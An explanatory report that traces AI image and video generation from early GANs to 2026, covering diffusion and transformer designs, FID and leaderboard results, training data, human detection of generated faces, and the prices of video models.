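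In hybrid designs, a language model produces a plan in the form of vectors, and a diffusion model turns the plan into a detailed image. *Baton* (Tu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) mentions several such image models and extends the idea to video with sound. Its language model plans six frames for each second of video, along with the sound for that second. It is trained to produce vectors that match the features that frozen vision and audio networks extract from the real clip. The diffusion model uses the plan through cross-attention. The plan has separate vectors for each place and moment, unlike an encoded prompt.

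A language model can also write a program that draws the picture. In *MaLiang-Harness* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used this method to produce images that met every criterion on 48 of 50 tasks.

How closely the main commercial systems follow these designs is not publicly known. OpenAI described GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive at release, but did not publish its size or full design. *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Nano Banana Pro is based on the language model Gemini 3 Pro and makes up to two intermediate images before the final one. It lists the model's number of weights, architecture details and training methods as undisclosed. The article also says that Google tuned Gemini 3 Pro on human preferences, using unspecified methods, and that Nano Banana Pro had the same training.

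### Which instructions still fail

By late 2026, the best models did well on prompts that asked for a few objects with given colours, counts and positions. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) report in *GenOlympiad* that scores on GenEval, which tests such prompts, rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. They therefore wrote 801 much harder prompts, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass on a boat whose needle points at the setting sun. The table gives the percentage of graded prompts for which an image met every requirement.

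| Type of prompt | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5, prompt rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, writing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the image | 41.5 | 30.4 | 62.2 | 65.4 |
| Answers that need computing | 38.1 | 6.5 | 55.8 | 58.4 |
| Exact quantities | 17.1 | 13.2 | 24.3 | 40.8 |
| Physical consistency | 13.1 | 8.1 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
| Space and perspective | 11.2 | 18.4 | 12.5 | 26.7 |
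| World knowledge | 10.5 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 27.5 |
| All nine types | 23.9 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 40.5 |

Rewriting the prompt more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's overall score without any change to the image model, so many of its failures must come from working out what to draw. For example, a language model can choose 23 numbers that add up to 131 and list them in the prompt. Rewriting helps much less with perspective, where the hard part is the drawing. GPT-6 Astra's programs can place an exact number of objects, but Hu and colleagues found the results less attractive.

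Hu and colleagues chose prompts that they expected to be hard, so the low scores do not show how well models handle everyday prompts. Software graded the images, and the researchers left out any that it could not check reliably. OpenAI's models have still improved steadily on the test, from 5.2 for GPT-Image-1 to 6.0, 10.2 and now 14.9.

Models also make mistakes when editing pictures. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) found that GPT-Image-1 and 1.5 tended to redraw the whole scene when asked to transform a picture, in one case giving a set of bottle caps new designs. In an example from *ImagenWorld* (2026), a model asked to add a pink and a yellow game character to a picture added a red one and a green one.

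## Images: how they went from small blurred faces to photorealism

The first GAN images, published in June 2014, were tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their networks on handwritten digits, greyscale faces 48 pixels wide and the 32 × 32 colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The digits were convincing, and the faces were recognisable but blurred. Most of the colour samples were blotches that vaguely suggested an animal or a vehicle.

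### Larger GANs, 2017 to 2019

A GAN that starts at full size has to learn the outline of a head and the texture of skin at the same time. In *Progressive Growing of GANs* (2017), Karras, Aila and colleagues at the chip company Nvidia started with images of 4 × 4 pixels. Once the networks could handle that size, the training program gradually blended in new layers that doubled the width and height, repeating this until the images reached 1024 × 1024. After training on 30,000 photographs of celebrities, the generator produced portraits with separate strands of hair, though some had mismatched earrings or backgrounds that looked melted. A 2018 report on malicious uses of AI included one of these portraits in a series showing how quickly generated faces had improved.

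StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila introduced in December 2018, changed how the random numbers enter the generator. A small network first converts them into settings called a style, which adjust every layer. The early layers control pose and the shape of the face, and the later ones control colour and fine texture, so a user can combine the pose of one face with the colouring of another. On a new set of 70,000 photographs, StyleGAN improved the FID to 4.40, from 8.04 for the progressive design. A second version, a year later, removed blobs that looked like water droplets and lowered the FID to 2.84.

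Faces are an easy case because researchers align every photograph so that the eyes fall in the same place. ImageNet, with its thousand categories of animals and objects, is much harder. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan made the first big advance on ImageNet with BigGAN, described in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018). They mostly scaled up existing methods, using two to four times as many weights and eight times as many images in each batch. At 128 × 128 pixels, the FID fell from 18.6 to 7.4. Training still collapsed eventually, so they used copies of the network saved before it did.

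### FID on ImageNet since 2018

Researchers have repeated one test ever since, which makes it the best like-for-like record of progress. The model receives a category and generates a 256 × 256 pixel image. The usual procedure, which *Few-Step Generation via Data-Space Iteration* (2026) follows, compares equal numbers of generated images from each category with the training photographs.

Diffusion overtook GANs on this test in May 2021, when Dhariwal and Nichol of OpenAI published *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. Without guidance, their network, ADM, scored 10.94, which was worse than BigGAN's 6.95. Adding classifier guidance, which Ho and Salimans later simplified, lowered the FID to 4.59. At each step, a gradient from a separate recognition network, trained on noisy images, moves the image towards the requested category. ADM also covered more of the data, with a recall of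 0.52 against BigGAN's 0.28, but it needed hundreds of network runs for each image.

The two newest results in the table below are from W-Flow and FiST, both from 2026. W-Flow, described by Han, Li and colleagues in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows*, generates an image in one step. FiST, from *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11*, takes a few steps.

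| System | Year | Network runs per image | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 2018 | 1 | 6.95 |
| ADM with guidance | 2021 | 500 | 4.59 |
| Latent diffusion with guidance | 2021 | 500 | 3.60 |
| DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer | 2022 | 500 | 2.27 |
| SiT-XL/2, the same design trained by flow matching | 2024 | 500 | 2.06 |
| MeanFlow | 2025 | 1 | 3.43 |
| Diffusion transformer on pretrained features | 2025 | Many | 1.13 |
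| W-Flow | 2026 | 1 | 1.29 |
| FiST | 2026 | A few | 1.11 |

One-step generation improved fastest. Han and colleagues list an FID score, where lower is better, of 34.24 for an early consistency model and 10.60 for a later one-step method. Their largest model reached 1.29, and a version with only 133 million weights in its generator reached 1.52. They say it is about 100 times as fast as multi-step models with a similar FID.

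The last three scores in the table are all below the 1.68 that Yang and colleagues calculated for real photographs, so they can't be read as further gains in realism. Training on the Fréchet distance itself can lead to what *AdvFD* (2026) calls "Fréchet hacking", though FiST at least did not do this.

Replacing Inception with a better recognition network doesn't solve the problem. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, trained a generator to match real photographs in the features of DINOv2, a much richer vision network. On a scale where real photographs score 1.00, the generator improved from 1.81 to 1.01. Its lizard became hard to tell from a photograph, but its typewriter still had an impossible arrangement of keys. The team therefore trained against ten networks and evaluated with fourteen, using a different measure of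 distance. Their best one-step generator scored 1.30 on this stricter test, still short of real photographs.

Settings can also affect a score more than the choice of method does. In *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026), a small MeanFlow model scored 113.34 in one step with strong guidance and 10.00 in a configuration with the guidance scale at 1. These figures use ImageNet's validation photographs as the reference, so they don't belong in the table above. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) found that both extra sampling steps and strong guidance could improve individual images while making the FID worse. Published scores normally use the settings that give the lowest FID, which don't necessarily make the best pictures.

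### How quality scaled with computing

DiT-XL/2, in the table above, came from an experiment that tested whether bigger networks make better images. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022), Peebles and Xie replaced the convolutional network used in most earlier diffusion models with a transformer. They kept Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and trained twelve versions on ImageNet for 400,000 steps each.

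They varied the size of the network, from 33 million to 675 million weights, and the size of the patches cut from the 32 × 32 latent. Patches 8 cells wide give 16 tokens, and patches 2 cells wide give 256, so smaller patches require much more computation with almost the same number of weights. The table shows the FID without guidance and, in brackets, the billions of operations needed for one run of the network.

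| Weights | 8-cell patches | 4-cell patches | 2-cell patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 million | 153.6 (0.4) | 100.4 (1.4) | 68.4 (6.1) |
| 130 million | 122.7 (1.4) | 68.4 (5.6) | 43.5 (23.0) |
| 458 million | 118.9 (5.0) | 45.6 (19.7) | 23.3 (80.7) |
| 675 million | 106.4 (7.4) | 43.0 (29.1) | 19.5 (118.6) |

The FID falls along every row and down every column. Computation predicted image quality better than the number of weights did. Two networks, with 33 million and 130 million weights, used nearly the same amount of computation and both scored 68.4. Across all twelve networks, the correlation between the FID and the logarithm of the computation was −0.93.

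Running a small network for more sampling steps did not make up for its size. The 458-million-weight network with 1,000 steps used about five times as much computation per image as the largest network with 128 steps, and still had a worse FID.

Peebles and Xie then trained the largest network for seven million steps, which lowered its FID to 9.62. Guidance lowered it further, to the 2.27 in the earlier table, so much of the apparent progress since BigGAN comes from guidance. But guidance can't explain the trend in the scaling experiment, because all twelve networks ran without it. Although the result covers only one dataset and one measure, it gave developers reason to expect that spending more on computing would produce better pictures without a new idea. It also let image researchers use the hardware and software that companies had already built for language models.

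### Web captions and the public systems of 2022

Models trained on ImageNet can draw only its thousand hand-labelled categories. Text-to-image models needed far more varied data, which was already on the web because many site owners attach a short description to each picture for blind visitors and search engines. LAION, a German non-profit, extracted these descriptions and the image links from an archive of web pages. It then used CLIP to score how well each description matched its picture, and discarded about nine pairs in ten. *LAION-5B*, by Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), describes the resulting list of 5.85 billion captioned images, of which 2.32 billion had English captions. By comparison, ImageNet's training set has 1.28 million photographs.

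Nobody individually inspected the billions of pictures in LAION's collection. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found that it included links to child sexual abuse images. LAION withdrew the collection and published a cleaned version in 2024.

With data on this scale, text-to-image generation went from research to mass use in about six months. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and at first limited access to people on a waiting list. Google described Imagen in May but didn't release it. Midjourney opened to the public in July. Stable Diffusion, which was trained on parts of LAION's collection, followed in August, and anyone could download its weights. Its developers reported that training took about 150,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia A100s, equivalent to 17 years on a single processor. That was a lot of computing for a university, but a start-up could afford it. Because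 latents had reduced the computation, people could run the finished model on a home graphics card, and thousands of programmers began to modify it.

Web captions, more computing, transformers and a loss that stayed stable as everything else grew all contributed to this progress, but it is hard to say how much each mattered. The scaling experiment is good evidence for computing, and web captions were needed because no labelled collection could have taught a model to follow open-ended prompts. The role of the stable loss is less clear. In *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2023), Kang, Zhu and colleagues trained a GAN with a billion weights on web captions and got a slightly better FID than Stable Diffusion on a standard set of captioned photographs. This showed that a large GAN was possible, though FID tends to favour GANs, and theirs needed a lot of redesign to train stably. The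 diffusion loss probably mattered mostly because it let many groups scale up at once without each having to solve the stability problem.

### Blind votes since 2022

FID on ImageNet misses most of the improvements users noticed after 2022, such as better composition, legible text and images that match the prompt more closely. Votes between pairs of images capture more of these improvements. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* still rates models from 2022 on the same scale as new ones. The table shows the highest-rated model released by each date, using ratings from late September 2026. The last column is calculated from those ratings.

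| Date | Highest-rated model | Elo | Expected wins against the model one row up |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 548 | |
| End of 2023 | Midjourney v6 | 874 | 87% |
| End of 2024 | Imagen 3 (v002) | 915 | 56% |
| End of 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 | 1,105 | 75% |
| September 2026 | GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 1,195 | 63% |

Progress was uneven, with a gain of 326 points in 2023 and only 41 in 2024. Part of the 2023 jump may be an artefact, because the leaderboard omits some older models, but it includes many models from 2024, and their ratings are close together. Progress sped up again in 2025, when OpenAI and Google gave language models a larger role in generating images. GPT Image 1, listed from April 2025, has a rating of 1,010, which is 234 points above DALL-E 3's.

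Those models brought two visible changes, legible text and editing by conversation. Earlier generators could manage a word or two on a sign, while the 2025 models could usually fill a menu or a poster with correctly spelled lines. Editing by conversation requires the rest of the picture to stay the same after each change. Companies have worked on both since. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) claims a gain of 91 Elo points over the previous version on prompts that involve text, compared with 79 overall. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in September that OpenAI's Images 2.5 followed instructions better over several turns and better preserved the subjects of reference photographs.

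OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) says that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) describes a new developer setting that controls how much the model plans a scene before drawing it. Low settings suit quick edits, and higher ones suit pictures with many elements.

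The newer model was not the highest rated, however. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology news site, gives these scores from the voting site Arena for 23 to 29 November:

| Model | Company | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | OpenAI | 1,430 |
| GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst, medium quality | OpenAI | 1,414 |
| MAI Image 2.7 | Microsoft | 1,378 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | SpaceXAI | 1,318 |
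| Nano Banana 2.1 | Google | 1,305 |
| Reve 2.1 | Reve | 1,302 |
| Seedream 5.5 | ByteDance | 1,296 |

OpenAI's best model would win about 67% of votes against Google's. In February, its lead was only 11 rating points, or about 52% of votes, according to OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026). Older systems have fallen far behind. In Arena's separate ranking for art prompts (2026), DALL-E 3 is 82nd of 88 models, three years after its release.

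Leading image models still make basic mistakes. For *GPT Image 2.6 vs Seedream 5.5 vs Nano Banana* (2026), the design software company Linearity gave five of them the same poster prompt on 4 December. Two spelled both requested lines perfectly, and three left out the text altogether, which is a different failure from the garbled lettering of 2022. Each model had only one attempt, so the test is weak evidence of how often this happens.

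*Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reports a test by the image company Everypixel in which thirteen production professionals compared AI-generated pictures and real photographs for commercial work. GPT Image 2 ranked above photographs overall but had no statistically clear advantage over them in direct comparisons. The professionals were choosing the better picture and weren't asked which one was real.

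### Whether people can tell

The best-known detection test with faces predates the public text-to-image systems. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, used 400 faces generated by StyleGAN2 and 400 matching photographs from its training set. The 315 participants judged 128 faces each and were right 48.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. Another 219 participants, who were taught about common faults beforehand and were told after each answer whether they were right, reached only 59%. A third group rated the generated faces slightly more trustworthy than the real ones, at 4.82 against 4.48 on a seven-point scale.

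People with an unusual ability to recognise faces are somewhat better at spotting generated ones. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested 283 of these super-recognisers and 381 people with ordinary ability, again on GAN faces. Without training, the ordinary group spotted about 31% of the fakes and the super-recognisers about 41%, so both groups took most of the fakes for real people. Separate groups were first trained for a few minutes to look for faults such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth. Of these, the ordinary group spotted about 51% and the super-recognisers about 64%. Training helped more than skill did, but it depends on faults that a later generator may not produce.

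The largest recent test found much higher accuracy, averaging 85.2%. For *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 each judged 20 portraits between August 2025 and January 2026. The fakes came from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. People on computers did 3.65 percentage points better than people on phones. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which reanalyses the data, gives accuracy of 85.7% for real photographs and 84.7% for generated ones, so participants showed little bias towards either answer. They were less accurate on ChatGPT-4o's portraits (80.4%) than on Imagen 3's (88.9%). The same paper reports that the best AI models that accept images now do better than young adults on this task, but judge their own reliability less well.

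Faces did not become less realistic between 2022 and 2025. Both tests took their real photographs from FFHQ, the collection StyleGAN2 had trained on, so StyleGAN2's faces shared the photographs' cropping, lighting and snapshot quality. ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 trained on all kinds of pictures and have recognisable styles. By 2025 many participants had seen plenty of AI portraits, and they may have been detecting the style as much as any flaw. If so, a user who asks for an ordinary-looking snapshot could presumably fool more people than these figures suggest.

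Even knowing a person may not help viewers tell a generated image of them from a real photograph. For the 2025 study *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, researchers had ChatGPT make new pictures from photographs of familiar people. They banned phones and showed the faces large enough to inspect properly, which should have made detection easier than on social media.

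The choice of images affects results at least as much as the choice of participants. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) built a test from 120 deliberately difficult cases, matching photographs from the web with carefully chosen Midjourney pictures. The 165 participants averaged 54%, more than 30 points below the portrait study, and improved little with repeated attempts. A hand-picked set is a fair test of deliberate deception, because a forger can also generate a hundred pictures and publish only the best one. It can't show how realistic a typical Midjourney picture is, or whether one model is better than another.

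## Video: how models keep a scene consistent over time

A video generator has to make every frame look real and keep the frames consistent with one another. If a woman turns her head away and back, her face has to stay the same. Her arm has to move as a real arm could, and the light on her coat has to change as she passes a window. Running an image model separately for each frame achieves none of this, because millions of different pictures fit the prompt "a woman in a red coat". At 24 frames per second, one second of video would show 24 different women. Even errors too small to see in a still picture, such as a wall that is slightly too bright, become flicker if they differ from frame to frame.

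### Adding layers for time

The first video diffusion models were image models with extra layers. In *Video Diffusion Models*, Ho, Salimans and colleagues (2022) trained a network on blocks of 16 frames, each 64 × 64 pixels. The ordinary image layers still processed each frame separately. After each spatial attention layer, the researchers added a temporal attention layer, in which each position draws on the same position in the other 15 frames. All 16 frames start as noise, and the network removes the noise from them together, so it can settle a detail such as the colour of a coat in every frame at once.

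Switching off the temporal layers turns the network back into an image model, so Ho and colleagues could train it on photographs as well as video, which improved its output. On clips of people doing 101 everyday activities and sports, it reached an Inception Score of 57, compared with 60 for real clips and about 33 for the best earlier model. The score means a recognition network could identify the actions, which is only indirect evidence that the frames were consistent with one another.

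Captioned video was scarce, so Singer, Polyak and colleagues (2022), in *Make-A-Video*, started with an image model trained on captioned pictures and added temporal layers. These layers at first passed the data through unchanged, so the new network began by making 16 unrelated pictures that all fitted the prompt. Training on video without captions then taught it how things move. A second network inserted four new frames between each neighbouring pair, which turned 16 frames into 76, and two more networks enlarged the frames.

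Enlarging a video can also cause flicker. The network has to invent fine detail, such as the weave of a cloth, and if it invents a different weave for each frame, the cloth shimmers. Singer and colleagues enlarged several frames together up to 256 × 256 pixels. At 768 × 768 pixels this took too much memory, so they enlarged each frame separately but started every frame from the same noise, which encouraged similar details.

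Less than a week later, *Imagen Video* (Ho, Chan and colleagues, 2022) described Google's system, a chain of seven diffusion models with 11.6 billion weights in total. The first model produced 16 frames of 40 × 24 pixels, at 3 frames a second, according to *Dreamix* (2023), a paper on video editing that used this system. Three of the other models added frames and three added pixels to each frame. The finished clip lasted 5.3 seconds and had 128 frames of 1280 × 768 pixels, or 8,192 times as many pixels in total as the first model's output.

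Only the first model used temporal attention. The others used convolutions across neighbouring frames, which need less memory, and early experiments showed no significant gain from using attention in those models. The system therefore determined who was in the scene and where they went while the clip was small enough to compare every frame with every other. But a quick movement, such as a hand clap, can fall between two of the first model's frames, so the later models have to fill it in from frames that don't show it.

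### Attention over space and time

Temporal attention compares only patches in the same place in different frames, which is a weakness when objects move. When a ball crosses the picture, the patch that showed it a moment ago now shows background. The network can connect the ball's two positions only indirectly, by alternating spatial and temporal layers.

*Video Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey with the same title as the 2022 paper, describes several alternatives. In full space-time attention, each patch draws on every patch in every frame. Causal attention limits each patch to earlier frames, and sparse causal attention limits it to only a few of those, typically the first frame and the one just before. The first frame is a fixed reference for what the characters look like.

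OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) introduced Sora, which replaced the convolutional network with a diffusion transformer. Its tokens are patches of the compressed video, each covering a small area over a short time. A photograph can be treated as a one-frame video, so a single network could train on pictures and clips of any shape and length.

Sora could generate up to a minute of high-definition video. OpenAI reported that people and objects often, "though not always", kept their appearance after being hidden or leaving the frame. It also acknowledged that objects sometimes appeared from nowhere and that long clips could become incoherent. OpenAI chose the published samples itself, so its report is good evidence of what Sora could do, but not of how often it did it. The report did not give the model's size or compare Sora with other systems.

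### What full attention costs

Full attention quickly requires a lot of computation, as Meta's video model Movie Gen shows. *Movie Gen* (2024) describes 16-second clips of 256 frames, each 768 × 768 pixels. Compression reduces a clip to 32 latent frames of 96 × 96 cells. Grouping the cells into 2 × 2 patches gives 48 × 48 = 2,304 tokens per latent frame, or 73,728 for the whole clip.

The table shows how many attention scores one attention operation computes for such a clip, for a single image and for a clip twice as long. The last column is for a network that applies spatial and temporal attention separately, as the 2022 models did.

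| Item | Tokens | Scores with full attention | Scores with separate attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 2,304 | 5.3 million | 5.3 million |
| 16-second clip | 73,728 | 5.4 billion | 172 million |
| 32-second clip | 147,456 | 21.7 billion | 349 million |

Under full attention, doubling a clip's length doubles the tokens and quadruples the scores, so a one-minute clip would need about 14 times as many scores as the 16-second clip. With separate attention, doubling the length only about doubles the scores, because almost all of them are within frames.

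The rest of the network's computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. Based on Movie Gen's layer sizes, attention accounts for roughly 60% of the computation for a 16-second clip, so doubling the length would slightly more than triple the total. The network has 48 layers and runs 50 times for each clip, and guidance requires a second prediction each time.

By the end of 2024, researchers had also tried compromises between the two kinds of attention. *Lumiere* (2024), for example, shrinks the clip in both space and time inside the network and uses temporal attention only where the clip is smallest.

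### Generating a long video in chunks

Another way to limit computation is to generate a short clip and then continue it. The model receives the end of one clip and generates the next, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the video's length. The difficulty is making the clips match.

Ho and colleagues first tried this in 2022 with a network trained only on whole 16-frame blocks. They put the old frames into part of the block, added the right amount of noise to them at each step, and let the network generate the rest. The new frames looked good in isolation but often did not fit the old ones, because the network only received the old frames with noise added. If the old frames show a red car, for example, its colour is barely detectable under heavy noise, so the new frames may already be forming a blue car by the time the noise is low enough for the red to show.

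Their solution adds a correction at each step. The network also reconstructs the old frames from the whole noisy block, and the program compares this reconstruction with the actual old frames. If the car is turning blue in the new frames, it will also come out slightly blue in the reconstructed old ones. The program uses calculus to work out which change to the new frames would reduce this error, then adjusts them in that direction.

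Even when neighbouring chunks match, small errors can build up. Suppose each five-second chunk raises the contrast by 3%. After 12 chunks, or one minute, the contrast is 43% too high, although no single join is noticeable. If the changes were random instead of always upward, they would partly cancel, and the typical error would be about 10%. As in pixel-by-pixel generation, each fault also makes the next input less like the real frames the model trained on. A model that receives only the last few frames also has no information about a character who left the picture earlier.

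One remedy, which Ho and colleagues also tried, is to generate widely spaced frames for the whole video first and fill the gaps later, so that every chunk has a fixed frame at both ends. Inconsistencies can still appear even with a guide to the whole clip. Movie Gen's enlarging stage had a complete low-resolution version to follow, but it worked in windows of 14 frames, and Meta's team found noticeable inconsistencies where one window met the next. They overlapped the windows and averaged the shared frames at every denoising step, which made the joins more consistent.

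### Movie Gen in detail

Meta has published more about Movie Gen than most companies have about their large video models. The main network has 30 billion weights and closely follows the design of Llama 3, Meta's language model, but it uses full attention and is trained by flow matching. A second network with 7 billion weights enlarges the output to 1080p, and a third with 13 billion adds sound.

Meta trained it on 100 million video clips and 1 billion images, both rounded to the nearest power of ten. Software cut longer videos into single shots of 4 to 16 seconds and discarded those with little motion, shaky camera work, too much text or near-duplicates elsewhere in the collection. A language model that accepts video then wrote a caption of about 100 words for each clip. In a test on a smaller version of the model, training on captions written from the video instead of from three still frames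 made the output match its prompts better, mostly because the motion was closer to the description.

Training moved from small images to large videos:

| Stage | Items processed | Most processors used at once |
|---|---|---|
| Images at 256 pixels | 1.94 billion | 1,536 |
| Images and video at 256 pixels | 395 million | 6,144 |
| Images and video at 768 pixels | 74 million | 6,144 |
| Fine-tuning on hand-picked video | A small set | 512 |

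The processors were Nvidia H100s. Starting with images saved time because a video clip has 32 times as many tokens as an image at the same resolution. The 768-pixel stage processed the fewest items of any stage before fine-tuning but used most of the computing. For fine-tuning, the final stage, people chose clips with good lighting and natural motion and corrected their captions. Raters preferred the fine-tuned model's videos to the earlier version's by a wide margin.

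Meta also trained versions with 5 to 30 billion weights on images and measured which size performed best for a given amount of computing. The results closely matched the pattern for Llama 3. The test covered only the first training stage and a narrow range of computing budgets, but it suggests that lessons from scaling language models also apply to video.

For the final comparisons, raters watched pairs of clips made from the same prompt. The table gives Movie Gen's net win rate, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

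| Question | Runway Gen-3 | Luma | Sora | Kling 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | +35 | +61 | +8 | +4 |
| Consistency between frames | +33 | +42 | +8 | +14 |
| Amount of motion | −2 | +24 | +9 | −10 |
| Natural motion | +19 | +29 | +4 | +1 |
| Resemblance to real video | +48 | +62 | +12 | +37 |

The rows for consistency and amount of motion are best read together, because a clip in which nothing moves is perfectly consistent, and a model can therefore raise its consistency by generating less motion. Movie Gen beat Kling on consistency but lost on amount of motion. Meta attributed that loss partly to Kling's occasional large, distorted movements.

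Meta ran these tests itself. The standard deviation for overall quality was about 5 points, so the lead over Sora is uncertain and the result against Kling is a tie. Sora was not yet public, so Meta had to use the clips OpenAI had published, which were probably among its best. To compensate, Meta picked one of five Movie Gen clips for each prompt. Meta used human raters because it found that automatic measures, including a video version of FID, did not match human judgments.

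### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Movie Gen's basic design, a transformer that denoises compressed video, remained the standard. *Wan* (2025), a report from Alibaba, describes two models that use it, with 1.3 billion and 14 billion weights. Alibaba released the code and weights of both, so other researchers could run and modify them. It reported that both models outperformed larger open models.

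*Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a single transformer that generates picture and sound together. ByteDance chose training clips partly for how well the sound matched the picture, and its captions described both. ByteDance also trained the network on silent video and on animating still images.

Its successor gives users a more direct way to keep a character consistent. According to *Seedance 2.0* (2026), the model accepts text, images, video and audio as references. If a user supplies photographs of an actor, the model can compare every shot with them, so the face has less chance to drift than when each shot depends on the last. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, a 2026 DeepLearning.AI article, gives the limits as nine images, three video clips and three audio clips. It also reports that Seedance 2.0 generates several shots, including the cuts between them, in a single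 pass.

The same article lists the model's architecture details, number of weights and training data as undisclosed, so nobody outside ByteDance can tell how much of the improvement came from the design, the data or the computing power. ByteDance said the remaining weaknesses include keeping detail stable and handling scenes with several subjects.

### Clip length, resolution and sound

In 2023 the first commercial services, such as Runway's Gen-2, made short, silent clips in which faces and hands often changed shape. In a widely shared clip from that spring, the actor Will Smith and his plate of spaghetti kept melting into each other. The scene became an informal test for later models. The table shows the main steps before and since.

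| Date | System | Longest clip | Resolution | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Imagen Video | 5.3 seconds | 1280 × 768 | No |
| February 2024 | Sora, preview | 1 minute | 1080p | No |
| October 2024 | Movie Gen | 16 seconds | 1080p | From a separate model |
| May 2025 | Veo 3 | 8 seconds | Up to 1080p | Yes |
| February 2026 | Seedance 2.0 | 15 seconds | 720p | Yes |
| July 2026 | MiniMax H3 | 15 seconds | 768p, or 2K with a closed module | Yes |
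| July 2026 | Seedance 2.5 | 30 seconds | Up to 4K | Yes |
| Second half of 2026 | FLUX 3 Video | 20 seconds | 1080p | Yes |
| November 2026 | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 15 seconds | 720p, enlarged to 4K | Yes |

Maximum clip length hardly grew after early 2024. No later system in the table matches the minute that OpenAI demonstrated in its Sora preview. Even Sora's public version was limited to 22 seconds, according to an AFP report in the Malay Mail in December 2024, which also noted that early reviewers found its realism inconsistent. One likely reason for the shorter clips is the amount of computation that attention requires, which a company with millions of users has to run for every clip. Later systems instead improved in sound, sharpness of detail and control.

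Users can now also edit a clip after generating it. Mediasat reported that Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, released on 5 November, can change the lighting or replace a product in response to a follow-up prompt, without generating the whole video again. Google says that faces, clothing and the text on packaging stay the same as the camera moves, but acknowledges that fast sports action and complex physics still cause problems.

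### Rankings and prices in 2026

On Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, voters compare two clips made from the same starting picture. These are selected results from a copy dated 24 August 2026, with the developers' prices for a minute of video:

| Model | Developer | Elo | Price per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | ByteDance | 1,191 | $9.07 |
| MiniMax H3 | MiniMax | 1,184 | $7.80 |
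| Gemini Omni Flash | Google | 1,182 | $6.00 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | SpaceXAI | 1,111 | $8.40 |
| HappyHorse-1.1 | Alibaba | 1,106 | $9.90 |
| Veo 3.1 | Google | 1,084 | $24.00 |
| Kling 3.0 Pro | KlingAI | 1,072 | $20.16 |
| Seedance 1.5 pro | ByteDance | 1,000 | $11.86 |
| LTX-2.3 Fast | Lightricks | 955 | $2.40 |

The margins of error for the top three overlap, so their order means little. In the ranking without sound, Gemini Omni Flash was first and Seedance 2.0 third.

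Comparing models from the same company shows the pace of improvement more clearly. Seedance 2.0 would win about 75% of votes against Seedance 1.5 pro, which ByteDance released only a few months earlier. Gemini Omni Flash came out in May, four months after Veo 3.1. It would win about 64% of votes against Veo 3.1 and is a quarter of the price.

Open models also caught up. MiniMax H3, which has 33 billion weights, would win about 79% of votes against LTX-2.3 Fast, an open model from March. The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model to top an AI video ranking* reports that H3 came first in video editing. But MiniMax has not released the 2K video module or the software that prepares prompts, and it allows commercial use only by companies with less than $20 million in revenue.

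Seedance 2.5 and FLUX 3 Video were not on the August leaderboard. The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs makes FLUX 3 Video generally available* reports that FLUX 3 Video scored 1,135 for clips made from text and 1,051 for clips made from an image in ratings published by its developer, Black Forest Labs. It ranked ahead of Gemini Omni Flash, MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.0 in these tests. The scores can't be compared with those in the table, and a developer's own test is weaker evidence than an independent vote.

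Prices depend heavily on resolution. When it works from text or an image, FLUX 3 Video costs $0.06 a second in draft mode, $0.17 in HD and $0.29 in Full HD. A 20-second Full HD clip therefore costs $5.80. Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash costs $0.07 a second at 720p, 30% less than the previous version, so a 15-second clip costs $1.05. People usually generate several clips before they get one they want, which raises the cost of a finished video.

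### OpenAI's withdrawal from Sora

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close both the Sora app and the service through which developers used the model. The DeepLearning.AI article summarises the reasons given in press reports. Sora's daily users had fallen from about 1 million at launch to fewer than 500,000, while running it cost an estimated $1 million a day. OpenAI reportedly moved the computing power to coding and business products.

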